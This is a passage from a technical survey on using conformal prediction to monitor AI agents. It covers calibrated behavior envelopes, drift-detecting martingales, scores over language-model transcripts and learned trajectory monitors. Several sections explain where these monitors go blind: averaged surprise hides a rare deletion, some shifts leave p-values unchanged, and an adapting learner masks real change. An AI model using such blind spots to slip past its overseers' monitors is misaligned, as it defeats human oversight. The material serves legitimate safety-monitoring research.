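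When L is below 1, guarantees are possible but need more data. Suppose the true share of merges is c + Lθ, where c is an unknown constant. The stable share is then c/(1−L), so an error of one percentage point in c becomes an error of two points in the stable share at L = 0.5 and ten points at L = 0.9. Since halving a statistical error takes four times as many episodes, the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1−L)². Compared with no feedback, that is 4 times as much data at L = 0.5, about 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. If the company needed 1,000 episodes without feedback, it would need about 100,000 at L = 0.9, which would take about 27 years to collect at ten episodes a day.

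One of their two algorithms matches this rate up to logarithmic factors but requires a smooth and strongly convex loss. The other needs fewer assumptions, but its data requirement grows as 1/(1−L)³. In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, the number of observations needed to bring the excess miss rate below 2 points was about 107/(1−L)² + 97. Raising L from 0 to 0.5 therefore multiplied that number by about 2.6 rather than 4, because some of the observations are needed even without feedback.

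In a simulation, loan applicants changed their data in response to a credit model. As manipulation became easier, the coverage of intervals calibrated on past applicants fell well below the 90% target. Retraining with new calibration data kept coverage close to 90%, but the intervals were wider.

**Estimating L.** Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L from pilot deployments and, if it is 1 or more, limiting how strongly predictions affect decisions. For a real agent, L is rarely known and hard to estimate. Suppose the company tries two predictors at a distance of 0.1, collects 500 episodes with each, and compares the share of merges, which is around half. Chance alone gives the difference between the two shares a standard deviation of about 0.032, or 0.32 after dividing by the distance. If the estimate of L were 0.7, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.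 Even a precise estimate would cover only one event and one pair of predictors, while L is an upper limit for all events and pairs. A pilot can therefore reveal strong feedback but can't rule it out. L may also change as employees learn how the system works.

### When nobody sees the outcome

Recalibrating the envelope requires knowing how episodes end, but overseers often intervene before then. Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes would breach the envelope if left alone. An overseer stops 100 episodes that look suspicious but haven't yet breached, and 60 of these would have breached later. The remaining 900 episodes contain 40 breaches, so a company that excludes the stopped episodes will calculate a breach rate of 4.4% instead of 10%. From the data alone, the company can conclude only that the rate without intervention is between 4%, if none of the stopped episodes would have breached, and 14%,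 if all of them would have.

Stopping an episode at the moment of breach loses less information. The company can still count the breach, but it doesn't know how large the score would have become, which it may need for recalibration. If 25 of 199 episodes breached and the company halted them all, it knows only 174 final scores. When the new threshold is the 180th smallest score, that score belongs to a halted episode, so the company knows only a lower limit for it. The cautious choice is to treat the halted scores as infinite, which makes the envelope infinite too.

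Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a study early, which statisticians call censoring. *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (Mao, 2026) defines the coverage determining time as the earliest time at which the record is enough to tell whether the final outcome lies in a given set. In one example, a patient dies on day 330 after spending 270 days alive and out of hospital. A predicted range of 100 to 200 days is known to be wrong on day 230, when the patient's total passes 200. A range of 140 to 340 is certain to be right from day 170, long before the exact total is known. For a trajectory band, a breach at any step shows immediately that the band has failed, but it is usually impossible to be sure that no breach will occur until the episode ends.

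Mao weights each case with an observed outcome by the inverse of the probability that observation lasts long enough to see it. If random server failures end 20% of episodes early, each episode that finishes inside the envelope counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 episodes. For censored cases, where observation ends before the outcome, Mao adds a model's estimate of the probability that the outcome would have been inside the envelope. Coverage is then asymptotically valid if either the censoring model or the outcome model is correct.

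This weighting assumes that, among cases with the same initial features, censoring doesn't depend on how the case develops. Server failures may satisfy this assumption, but stopping runs because they look suspicious violates it. The probability of observation must also stay well above zero. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) warns that otherwise a few cases with very large weights dominate the estimate, and the coverage error can be large. If the overseer always stops an episode that passes 40 records by step 10, the probability is zero and no weighting can recover what would have happened.

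A similar problem arises when the company chooses between letting the agent work alone and supervising it. Coverage over all logged episodes may be right even if the envelope for unsupervised work is much too narrow. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) simulated this kind of failure with 20,000 outcomes. Adaptive conformal inference kept logged coverage almost exactly on target, but coverage for the action not taken got worse as the difference between the actions increased. Dividing each observed breach by the probability of the chosen action corrected this. As with known policy changes, the correction requires knowing those probabilities. It also requires that no unrecorded factor influence both the choice and the outcome.

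### What random observation buys

The company can create known probabilities by leaving some decisions to chance. Each run the overseer wants to stop could have a one-in-five chance of continuing on a copy of the database, where it can do no harm. In the earlier example, about 20 of the 100 suspicious runs would continue and about 12 would breach. Each of those 12 represents five breaches, which gives 60, and adding the 40 observed directly gives the correct total of 100. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with a range of ten points without random observation. Agents and employees must not be able to tell which runs continue, since they might behave differently in those runs.

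Online methods can use the same idea. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends quantile tracking to a robot that sees the correct outcome only with some probability p at each step. In a version with constant p, the threshold stays the same when the outcome is missing, and the method divides the usual update by p when it isn't. According to *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026), the excess over the target loss after T outcomes is at most

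B/(ηT) + 1/(pT)

where B is the largest possible threshold and η is the step size. With B = 1,000 records, η = 10 and T = 10,000, observing only 5% of outcomes raises the bound from 1.01 to 1.2 percentage points. But the threshold becomes much more erratic, because an observed breach now widens the envelope by 180 records instead of 9. Reducing η to 0.5 restores steps of 9 records but raises the bound to about 20 points.

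In a harder setting, the system never observes the outcome for any prediction it uses. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) lets the system either issue a prediction set or request the correct answer in each round, but not both. Over T rounds, its method requests answers at random in a share T^(−1/3) of rounds, or 4.6% for T = 10,000. Each answer shows how every candidate threshold would have performed, so the method can shift toward the better ones. Its expected coverage falls short of a chosen level by at most a constant times T^(−1/3). With 20 candidate thresholds and 10,000 rounds, this bound still allows a shortfall of about 21 percentage points.

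One test of the method used a monitor that sorts prompts to a language model into 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. Adversarial rewording reduced the underlying classifier's accuracy from 79% to 59%. The method received correct answers for only about 5% of prompts, and its prediction sets were somewhat larger at the same coverage than those of adaptive conformal inference, which received all the answers. However, the method's guarantee assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply when employees react to earlier envelopes.

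Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, allow behavior to react to the envelope. In their setting, the system sees the outcome if the prediction set contains it and otherwise learns only that the set missed, as when a company halts every episode that breaches its limit. Their method draws each threshold at random from a list and gradually favors those with a low loss. A miss also provides information about other thresholds, because an episode that breaches a limit of 25 records would also have breached a limit of 20.

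The guarantee comes from comparing the method with the widest threshold, which never misses. For α = 0.1, apart from a small term for width that fades over time, the loss is 0.91 for a miss and 0.19 for a covered outcome, a difference of 0.72. If the method's average loss exceeds that of the widest threshold by 0.05, its miss rate can be at most about 0.05/0.72, or 7%. The guarantee does not limit excess width. With 20 thresholds and 10,000 outcomes, one term of the published bound is still above 20 percentage points.

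In tests with 50,000 outcomes, the method's miss rate approached its 15% target on image recognition, even when the scoring function changed over time. When the method predicted aircraft wing noise, its miss rate stayed below a 10% target, but it produced larger prediction sets than a method that saw every outcome.

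## Testing an envelope and detecting when it stops holding

The company can rarely prove that its episodes are exchangeable, that drift is slow or that feedback is weak. But it can test the finished envelope on new episodes before relying on it, and keep checking it during use.

### The audit before use

An audit needs episodes that played no part in training the forecaster, choosing the scales or setting the threshold. They should also be more recent than the calibration episodes, because a random split of one log hides drift. If the envelope fails and the company adjusts it, the next audit needs a new set of episodes. Otherwise the company could keep adjusting the envelope until it passed by chance.

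With 200 fresh episodes and 90% true coverage, the company should expect 20 breaches. The standard error of the measured breach rate is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. If the company counts 30 breaches, the 95% confidence interval for the envelope's true breach rate is about 11% to 21%, so the envelope is probably too narrow. The count is weaker evidence that behavior has changed, because an unrepresentative calibration set could also have made the envelope too narrow. If all the episodes are exchangeable, chance variation in the calibration and test sets gives the measured breach rate a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and 30 or more breaches occur about 7% of the time.

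Even a breach rate of exactly 10% can hide failures. The table gives possible findings from an audit with 20 breaches in 200 episodes.

| Measurement | Finding | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Step of first breach | 15 of 20 after step 40 | Scales too small for late steps |
| Task type | 6 of 20 merges and 14 of 180 corrections breach | Threshold too low for merges |
| Time window | 2, 3, 6 and 9 breaches in successive groups of 50 episodes | Drift |
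| Average width | 48 records, compared with 50 for a constant-width band around the average older run | Forecaster adds almost nothing |

A high breach rate in a small group can be due to chance. If the true breach rate for merges were 10%, 6 or more breaches in 20 would occur only about 1% of the time, but a company that checked ten such groups would see at least one such result about 11% of the time. It should choose the groups in advance and confirm surprising results on new episodes. The rise over time in the table is stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce a trend this steep in less than 2% of audits. For an envelope that adjusts after every outcome, the time windows matter most, because breaches can cluster while the average breach rate stays on target.

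The width comparison is fair only if both bands have the same target coverage, use the same calibration episodes and are never empty.

### Betting against exchangeability

If the company repeated the audit every week, and each audit had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be 93%. A conformal test martingale avoids this problem by combining all the evidence into a single number that an operator can check after every episode.

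The number depends on conformal p-values, which rank each new score among all the scores so far. If sₙ is the latest of n scores, its p-value is

pₙ = (number of scores above sₙ + uₙ × number of scores equal to sₙ) / n

where uₙ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, and the second count includes sₙ itself. If the new score is the third highest of 200 and there are no ties, the p-value is between 0.010 and 0.015. Strange episodes have small p-values. If the episodes are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1.

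The p-values are independent only if the company adds each new score to the reference set, even when the envelope's threshold stays fixed. If it compared every episode with the same 199 scores, an unlucky calibration set could make all later p-values too small, and evidence of a change would accumulate although nothing had changed.

A gambler can test exchangeability by starting with a capital of 1 and betting that the p-values are not evenly distributed. Before each episode, the gambler picks a betting function f, which is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. After the episode, the capital is multiplied by f(p). Under exchangeability the game is fair, so the expected capital after the next episode equals the current capital, which makes the capital a martingale. A large capital is evidence against exchangeability.

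Ville's inequality limits how often this evidence misleads. Under exchangeability,

P(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. The expected capital from a fair game is at most 1 under any stopping rule, so the probability of reaching 100 can't exceed 1%. This limit holds for as long as the monitor runs, however often the operator checks it.

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses the betting function f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5). Setting ε = −1 gives f(p) = 1.5 − p, which is a bet on small p-values. The table shows this bet over six episodes.

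| Episode | p-value | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 2.90 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 4.29 |

A capital of 4.29 is weak evidence, since Ville's inequality allows up to a 23% chance of reaching it under exchangeability. Nine more p-values of 0.05 would take the capital past 100. Vovk and colleagues' full rule, the Simple Jumper, divides the capital equally among betting on small p-values, betting on large ones and not betting. It redistributes 1% of the total before each episode, so it can switch bets later. On the same six p-values, it would end with about 1.8.

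### How long detection takes

Small changes take much longer to detect than large ones. Suppose the gambler bets only on whether an episode breaches a 90% envelope and correctly guesses the new breach rate. If the rate rises to 20%, the best bet doubles the capital after a breach and multiplies it by 8/9 otherwise. At the average growth rate, the capital goes from 1 to 100 in about 100 episodes, or ten days at ten episodes a day. Reaching 100 takes about 380 episodes after a rise to 15%, and only 9 after a rise to 50%. Real delays are longer, because the gambler doesn't know the new rate and the new scores gradually join the reference set, which makes later ones look less unusual.

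The choice of score also affects how quickly a monitor detects a change. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. With a random forest, a common prediction method, the median delay was 70 wines when the score was the signed prediction error and 222 when it was the absolute error. The largest scaled error in a trajectory is also an absolute measure, so the company may want a second monitor that uses signed errors.

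A long quiet period slows detection because the gambler loses money throughout it. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the Simple Jumper's capital typically fell by a factor of ten about every 580 observations. After roughly 1,750 such episodes, it would be about 0.001 and would have to grow 100,000-fold to reach 100. One remedy is the CUSUM procedure, which raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of c since any earlier time. The average time to a false alarm is then at least c episodes, but a false alarm will eventually happen.

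*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) reported early simulations in which detection delays were comparable to those of methods given approximate knowledge of the distributions. But in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove that a standard martingale's delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their method starts a new bet at every episode and combines the results, so recent bets don't carry old losses. In one simulation with a 5% limit on false alarms, it detected the change up to about 350 times faster, although the simulation used a simpler version of the method than the one their main theorems cover.

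For late changes, they show that the leading term of the best possible delay is

ln T / D

where T is the number of episodes before the change and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the new distribution is from the old one. For bell curves whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. With T = 1,000, the formula gives about 10 episodes for a shift of 1.2 standard deviations and about 150 for a shift of 0.3.

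Some changes may never trigger an alarm. If behavior changes after 199 episodes, only those episodes distinguish the record from one that followed the new behavior throughout, and waiting longer doesn't add to them. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that any detector with a distribution-free limit on false alarms will detect some changes with a probability barely above that limit.

### Changes that leave the p-values alone

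A large change in the data can go undetected if it doesn't affect the scores. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated pairs of an input and an outcome, and calculated the score from the true relationship between them. When the averages moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the capital exceeded 10²⁵⁵. When they moved further, to (20, 10), the p-values stayed evenly distributed and the capital fell, because this shift left the relationship between input and outcome unchanged.

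Coverage also stayed correct after the larger shift. Similarly, if employees start asking the agent to edit 200 records instead of 20, and the forecaster remains equally accurate, the envelope still works and the monitor raises no alarm. But the company may well want to know about the larger edits, so it needs a separate monitor for the instructions or the raw counts.

The betting function can also miss a change. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) uses the Simple Jumper as a baseline, which detects only shifts in the average p-value. Suppose an agent becomes more predictable on some tasks and more erratic on others, so that p-values of 0.02 and 0.98 alternate. The bet 1.5 − p then loses 23% of its capital on each pair. The paper's alternatives include bets on the spread of the p-values, such as f(p) = 1 + (6p² − 6p + 1), which multiplies the capital by about 3.5 on each pair.

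### Tolerating expected changes

An ordinary martingale may raise an alarm over the bulk merges at the end of the financial year, even if the company expected them. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted p-values to avoid such alarms. A weighted p-value adds up the normalized likelihood-ratio weights of the higher-scoring episodes instead of counting them, as in the correction for a policy change. Suppose merges rise from 10% to 30% of tasks, and 10 of the 199 logged episodes score higher than a new merge. If those 10 are all merges, the new merge's ordinary p-value is about 0.05, but its weighted p-value is about 0.15, so it looks less unusual.

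WATCH runs two martingales, one of which monitors only the inputs. When that one detects a shift, WATCH starts training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and uses it to estimate the weights. The main martingale uses these weights to test whether outcomes still depend on inputs as before. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the weights to correct. If only the main one does, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

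In a test on medical expenditure data, a harmless shift began after 500 of 3,000 observations. Coverage of the ordinary intervals rose, yet the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage at the 90% target and raised no alarm. On images with increasing brightness distortion, WATCH raised an alarm only at the most severe of three levels, while the ordinary martingale responded to even the mildest.

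The researchers also changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes and measured the average delay, in observations, over 200 runs. All the methods in the table had a 1% limit on false alarms.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Tracking the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

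Tracking the miss rate was slower partly because it ignores how strange each observation was. When the researchers instead limited the average frequency of false alarms, the advantage was much smaller, and it disappeared on the bicycle data.

The guarantee for weighted p-values requires correct weights, so an alarm may mean only that the classifier estimated them badly. It also requires that the next episode may depend on which earlier episodes occurred, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a correction to their paper. The input shifts they tested satisfy it, but an agent that learns from its latest runs may not. In practice, WATCH stops adding scores to the reference set once it starts adapting, so its p-values are no longer exactly independent.

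### When the learner produces the scores

Exchangeability can fail even if nothing outside the system changes. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) study forecasting systems that learn from their latest errors and feed the same errors to a martingale. With a 5% limit on false alarms, at most about 3 of 60 runs should produce a false alarm.

In one simulation, the data-generating process stayed the same while the system learned how noisy the data were. As its noise estimate settled, the average score rose from 90.2 to 96.1, so new scores looked high compared with earlier ones. Each of the 11 versions that learned the noise level raised false alarms in all 60 runs, while the eight comparable versions with a fixed noise level did so in only 1 to 3.

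Overlapping forecasts cause a similar problem even without learning. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 outcomes used to score them. In a simulation with a fixed scoring rule, this overlap raised the number of false alarms from 2 or 3 in 60 runs to 58 or 59. The alarm rate was about 97% because Ville's inequality, which would guarantee a rate of at most 5%, doesn't apply to these scores. Using forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee for the fixed rule. For a system that was still learning, it reduced alarms but didn't restore the guarantee.

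Learning can also hide real changes. In a test that added a lasting change to real data, a detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it used the errors of the original, frozen forecasting model, but in none when it used the errors of the adapting system. The company should therefore keep a frozen copy of its forecaster for monitoring, even if the envelope in use adapts. For an agent that never resets, it should score windows that don't overlap. Neither step is enough if the record is dependent, since the frozen models' errors also caused alarms in all 45 runs on the original data, without the added change.

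### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is evidence that the p-values aren't behaving as they would if the episodes were exchangeable. It doesn't identify the cause or show that coverage has fallen. Crossing a threshold of 100 doesn't mean that a change is 99% likely, because that probability also depends on how common changes are. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that how to respond to an alarm is a separate design choice.

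The company should first look at the recent episodes. If episodes like these could do irreversible damage, it should stop the agent or require approval for each run. If the p-values are mostly large, the agent has become more predictable and the envelope is probably too wide. If they are mostly small but the episodes are harmless, the company can widen the envelope temporarily while it collects new data, though the wider envelope has no guarantee for the new behavior. If the company recalibrates before checking the episodes, the new envelope could include harmful behavior.

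Recalibration at α = 0.1 needs at least nine episodes of the new behavior, and many more for reliable coverage. To decide how much of the log to keep, Vovk and colleagues suggest running a martingale backwards from the latest data until it detects a change. Episodes collected after the alarm are better for recalibration, because those just before it helped to trigger it. The company can then restart the monitor with a capital of 1, but each restart adds a further false-alarm risk of up to 1%.

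Automatic responses to alarms also need testing. In the experiments of Han and colleagues, each alarm reset part of the forecasting system and made it learn faster for 50 steps. With immediate feedback, the system's errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs, compared with only one run without the reset.

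## Applying envelopes to language-model agents

Calibration and monitoring use only scores, so a trajectory doesn't have to consist of numbers. The record-editing agent is a language model, and the transcript of a run is text: the instruction, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls with their arguments, and the tools' replies. The cumulative count of changed records summarizes only part of that text. To cover more of it, the company needs a score s(τ) that turns a whole transcript into a single number. The envelope is then the set of all transcripts with s(τ) ≤ q, where q is the usual ranked calibration score. The coverage guarantee is the same as for a band of counts, but nobody can draw this set or review it in advance. An operator can only check whether a given run is in it.

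### What different scores can miss

Numeric features, such as money spent, records changed or failed calls, give the simplest scores. An operator can translate the threshold into a limit on each feature. But a count of changed records doesn't distinguish an overwritten bank account from a corrected postcode. Adding features captures some of these differences but loosens the limits on the other features. For 90% overall coverage with ten independent features, each feature has to stay within its limit about 99% of the time.

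The company can also score how improbable a run's sequence of tool calls is. It fits a model on older runs to predict each call from the history before it. The surprise of call aₜ is −ln P(aₜ | hₜ), which is large for unexpected calls. The company then has to combine the surprises of all the calls in a run. In the table, a routine call has a probability of 80% and a rare one, such as a deletion, 0.1%.

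| Run | Total surprise | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 routine calls | 11.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 calls, one of them rare | 8.9 | 0.89 | 6.9 |
| 50 calls, one of them rare | 17.8 | 0.36 | 6.9 |

A long routine run has a higher total surprise than a short run with a deletion. Averaging the surprise hides a deletion in a long run. The largest single surprise reveals a deletion in both short and long runs, but misses a series of mildly unusual calls. None of these three scores detects a common call with a harmful argument unless the model also predicts arguments.

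A run can also be improbable without failing. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two older methods of this kind on records from four agent benchmarks. Both methods learned from successful runs and averaged the surprise of the events so far. With thresholds meant to flag 10% of successful runs, they caught between 8% and 56% of failed ones, depending on the method and benchmark. Such methods can miss an agent that fails by repeating an ordinary repair, because no single step is improbable.

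Distances in a learned representation can account for the wording. An embedding model turns each step into a vector, so that steps with similar meanings lie close together, and the score is the distance to the nearest steps in older runs. Combining steps is again difficult. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) averaged the vectors of all steps in a run and applied three standard anomaly detectors. The best reached an F1 score of 0.69, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught). As with surprise, the average hides a few bad steps, while the largest distance can't detect familiar steps in the wrong order. Embeddings may also place "delete 20 records" very close to "delete 2,000 records".

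A company with access to the agent's weights could use the agent's internal activations instead of its text. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how promising each step is by sampling many continuations from it. The method uses conformal p-values to label the step as successful or failing, then trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. The bound on labeling errors assumes independent data from one distribution and applies to one step at a time, not to a whole run.

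A learned anomaly score comes from a model trained on examples of bad runs, real or artificial. It can combine content, order and context, but it may miss failures unlike those in its training data.

Whichever score the company chooses, it must freeze every part of that score before calibration, including the embedding model and the prompt of any language model that acts as a judge. If a vendor updates the judge later, old and new scores are no longer comparable, and the guarantee fails even though the agent hasn't changed. Huang and colleagues let a language model propose how to extract fields from raw logs, but freeze the extraction rules before training their monitor.

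### A score for the record-editing agent

The company could combine counts with surprise:

R = max( maxₜ |yₜ − mₜ| / sₜ , maxₜ uₜ / 3 )

The first part is the largest scaled count error from before. In the second, uₜ is the surprise of call t, and 3 is a typical value of the largest surprise in the older runs. The company computes R for its 199 calibration episodes and takes the 180th smallest value, which might be 2. A new run then breaches the envelope if its count is ever more than two scales from the forecast, or if any call has a surprise above 6, which means a probability below about 0.25%.

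At ten episodes a day, α = 0.1 means about one breach to review each day. With α = 0.01 there would be one every ten days, but the threshold would be the second-highest score in the log.

When the company replaces the underlying model, the old scores no longer come from the same distribution as new ones, so the guarantee no longer holds. Likelihood ratios can correct for this only if the company knows the action probabilities of both versions, which the provider of a hosted model may not reveal. The company can instead run the new model on the 199 logged instructions, each on its own copy of the database. The new scores restore the guarantee if the instructions and starting conditions are exchangeable with future ones. The forecasts and the surprise model can still come from the old agent's runs, because they affect only the size of the envelope. However, a replay can't reproduce the answers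 an employee would give to the agent's questions during a run.

If the surprise model gives an unseen tool a probability of 0.1%, each call to it adds 6.9/3 = 2.3 to the score, so every run that uses the tool breaches the envelope. If 30% of runs use it and the other runs stay inside the envelope 90% of the time, coverage falls to 63%. These breaches may suit a company that wants to review the first uses of a new tool anyway. With a score based only on record counts, the tool could go unnoticed.

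**A new kind of task.** Suppose 5% of instructions are now refund requests, which the agent has never handled, and everything else stays the same. Overall coverage is still at least 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%, but coverage for refunds may be zero. The company can review every refund until it has at least nine, then calibrate a separate envelope for them. With only nine episodes, though, the true coverage of that envelope is very uncertain.

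### Confidence in steps and confidence in runs

One candidate score is the agent's own stated confidence. A language model can estimate the chance that an action is right or that the whole run will succeed. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the steps with a stated confidence of 80% succeed.

Lin and colleagues illustrate with two steps and a fair coin why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run. Suppose both steps succeed on heads and both fail on tails. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. A confidence of 50% is still calibrated for each step, but the run never succeeds. In general, if the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and have correlation ρ,

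P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂) )

Confidence in single steps contains no information about ρ. The example assumes that a run succeeds only if every step does, so it doesn't apply directly to agents that can repair their mistakes.

They then measured stated confidence in four models. Two of them, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, did household tasks in a text simulation, with a limit of 50 steps. The other two, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered questions by searching for information, with a limit of six steps. In the household tasks, a step counted as correct if it left the agent no farther from its goal, according to an expert planner.

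Errors clustered in the same runs. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicts that 49% of runs have no wrong step in that span, but 62% had none. Over all 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. This clustering also makes the union bound too conservative.

At every step, the models also estimated the probability that the whole run would succeed. The table shows how many percentage points the average estimate was above the actual success rate.

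| Model and task | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | +30 | +83 |

All four models were far too confident late in the run, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 estimates. An average over all steps would partly hide this for the two Qwen models, because they were underconfident early in the run.

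A good score must also rank successful runs above failed ones. In the household tasks, a randomly chosen estimate from a successful run was higher than one from a failed run only 53% of the time for Qwen and 29% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. A forecast based on the step number alone achieved 76% and 77%. Llama probably did so poorly partly because its confidence rose as runs went on, and failed runs lasted longer. On the questions, stated confidence ranked runs better than the step number did, clearly so for Gemini.

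Recalibration doesn't solve this problem. For Llama, it removed almost all the calibration error by changing every estimate to about 11%. Similarly, an envelope based on Llama's confidence would have valid coverage, but the runs it flagged would not be the ones most likely to fail.

### Guarantees for chained classifiers

Some agents work in stages that different vendors have trained and calibrated. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* studies a security agent that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Each stage outputs a set of possible labels, and a trajectory counts as covered if each set contains the true label for its stage. A behavior envelope instead predicts the agent's own actions. An agent could have perfect label coverage and still respond to an attack in an unusual or harmful way.

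With the Bonferroni correction and a 90% target, trajectory coverage averaged 92.7% over 12 configurations (six language models on two datasets), with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Coverage is expected to exceed the target somewhat when the stages fail on the same inputs. If each stage misses the true label 5% of the time, coverage is 90% when the misses never coincide and 91.7% when their correlation is 0.30, the average in the study.

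An operator with enough data to measure this overlap can use it to prove a tighter bound. A direct audit of cases recorded at both stages gave a bound on the failure rate that was 13.7% tighter than Bonferroni's when the sample was large enough, but looser when it was too small. A method that uses only a certificate for each stage and a bound on their overlap tightened Bonferroni's bound by 0.6%. For operators who can obtain the raw scores from every stage, the paper recommends calibrating the maximum of those scores instead.

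The guarantee failed when the traffic changed. In 12 tests, classifiers calibrated on one dataset labeled traffic from the other, and the prediction sets of a single stage missed the true label 100% of the time, even where the most likely label was correct in up to 78% of cases. For example, a classifier might usually give the correct label a probability of 99% on familiar traffic, and calibration might exclude any label below 95%. If the classifier gives the correct label only 70% on unfamiliar traffic, the prediction set leaves that label out even though it is still the most likely one. In the tests, between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the failure without knowing any true labels.

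### Monitors that learn from past runs

Four recent systems learn to recognize abnormal or dangerous runs.

| Monitor | Main test results | Finite-sample guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | F1 of 81.8%, averaged over normal and abnormal runs; 53.8% on locating the error | None |
| Trajectory Guard | F1 of 0.88 to 0.94 on artificial anomalies; caught 86% and 92% of anomalies in two external collections | None |
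| ProbGuard | Strictest setting cut unsafe household runs from 40.6% to 2.6%, and completed tasks from 59.4% to 10.4% | Possible under a Markov assumption, but the tests used too few runs |
| PrefixGuard | Caught 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% | On false alarms only |

For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took about 32,000 correct runs and had a language model insert an error into each and continue from there. They then trained a small language model on the correct and corrupted versions to judge whether a run contains an error and name the first wrong step. The best model they tested without this training had an F1 of 70.4% for detection and almost never located the error. When they left household tasks out of the training data, detection F1 on those tasks fell only from 83.8% to 83.1%, but the localization score fell from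 52.5% to 38.3%. An operator who wants to undo an agent's work from the first mistake should therefore be careful with new kinds of task.

Trajectory Guard trains a neural network on ordinary runs only, to match each plan to its task and to reconstruct the sequence of steps. A poor match or reconstruction suggests an anomaly. Advani chose the alarm threshold to maximize F1 on a validation set, which doesn't limit the rate of false alarms or missed anomalies on future runs. F1 was 0.96 for runs of two to five steps and 0.87 for runs of more than ten. The two external collections contain only anomalous runs, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. On the artificial data, the monitor's precision of 94% and recall of 91% correspond to false alarms in about 5% of ordinary runs. But nearly half of those test runs were anomalous. If only 1% of a company's runs were anomalous, about five out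 of six alarms would be false.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often past runs moved from one combination of facts to another and uses these counts to calculate the probability that the current run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a chosen limit, the monitor stops the agent or sends it a warning. With a limit of 90%, stopping the agent produced the result in the table, while warning it left 14.1% of runs unsafe but let it complete 47.7% of its tasks. In simulated driving, the monitor raised no false alarms with a limit of 30%, but with a limit of 70% it raised one on every safe drive.

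ProbGuard's theory guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. The guarantee assumes that the future depends only on the current combination of facts. It requires 530 to about 100,000 runs for the household tasks and 185 to 1,016 for driving. The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

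PrefixGuard comes closest to a behavior envelope. A neural network reads the run so far and estimates the risk of failure within a chosen number of steps. Its only training labels are how past runs ended. A run's score is its highest estimated risk, and the alarm threshold is the score at the usual conformal rank among successful calibration runs. If successful runs are exchangeable, the next one has at most a 10% chance of triggering a false alarm. This guarantee does not limit missed failures. In the tests, an average of 15% to 39% of a failed run remained when the alarm came, counting missed failures as zero.

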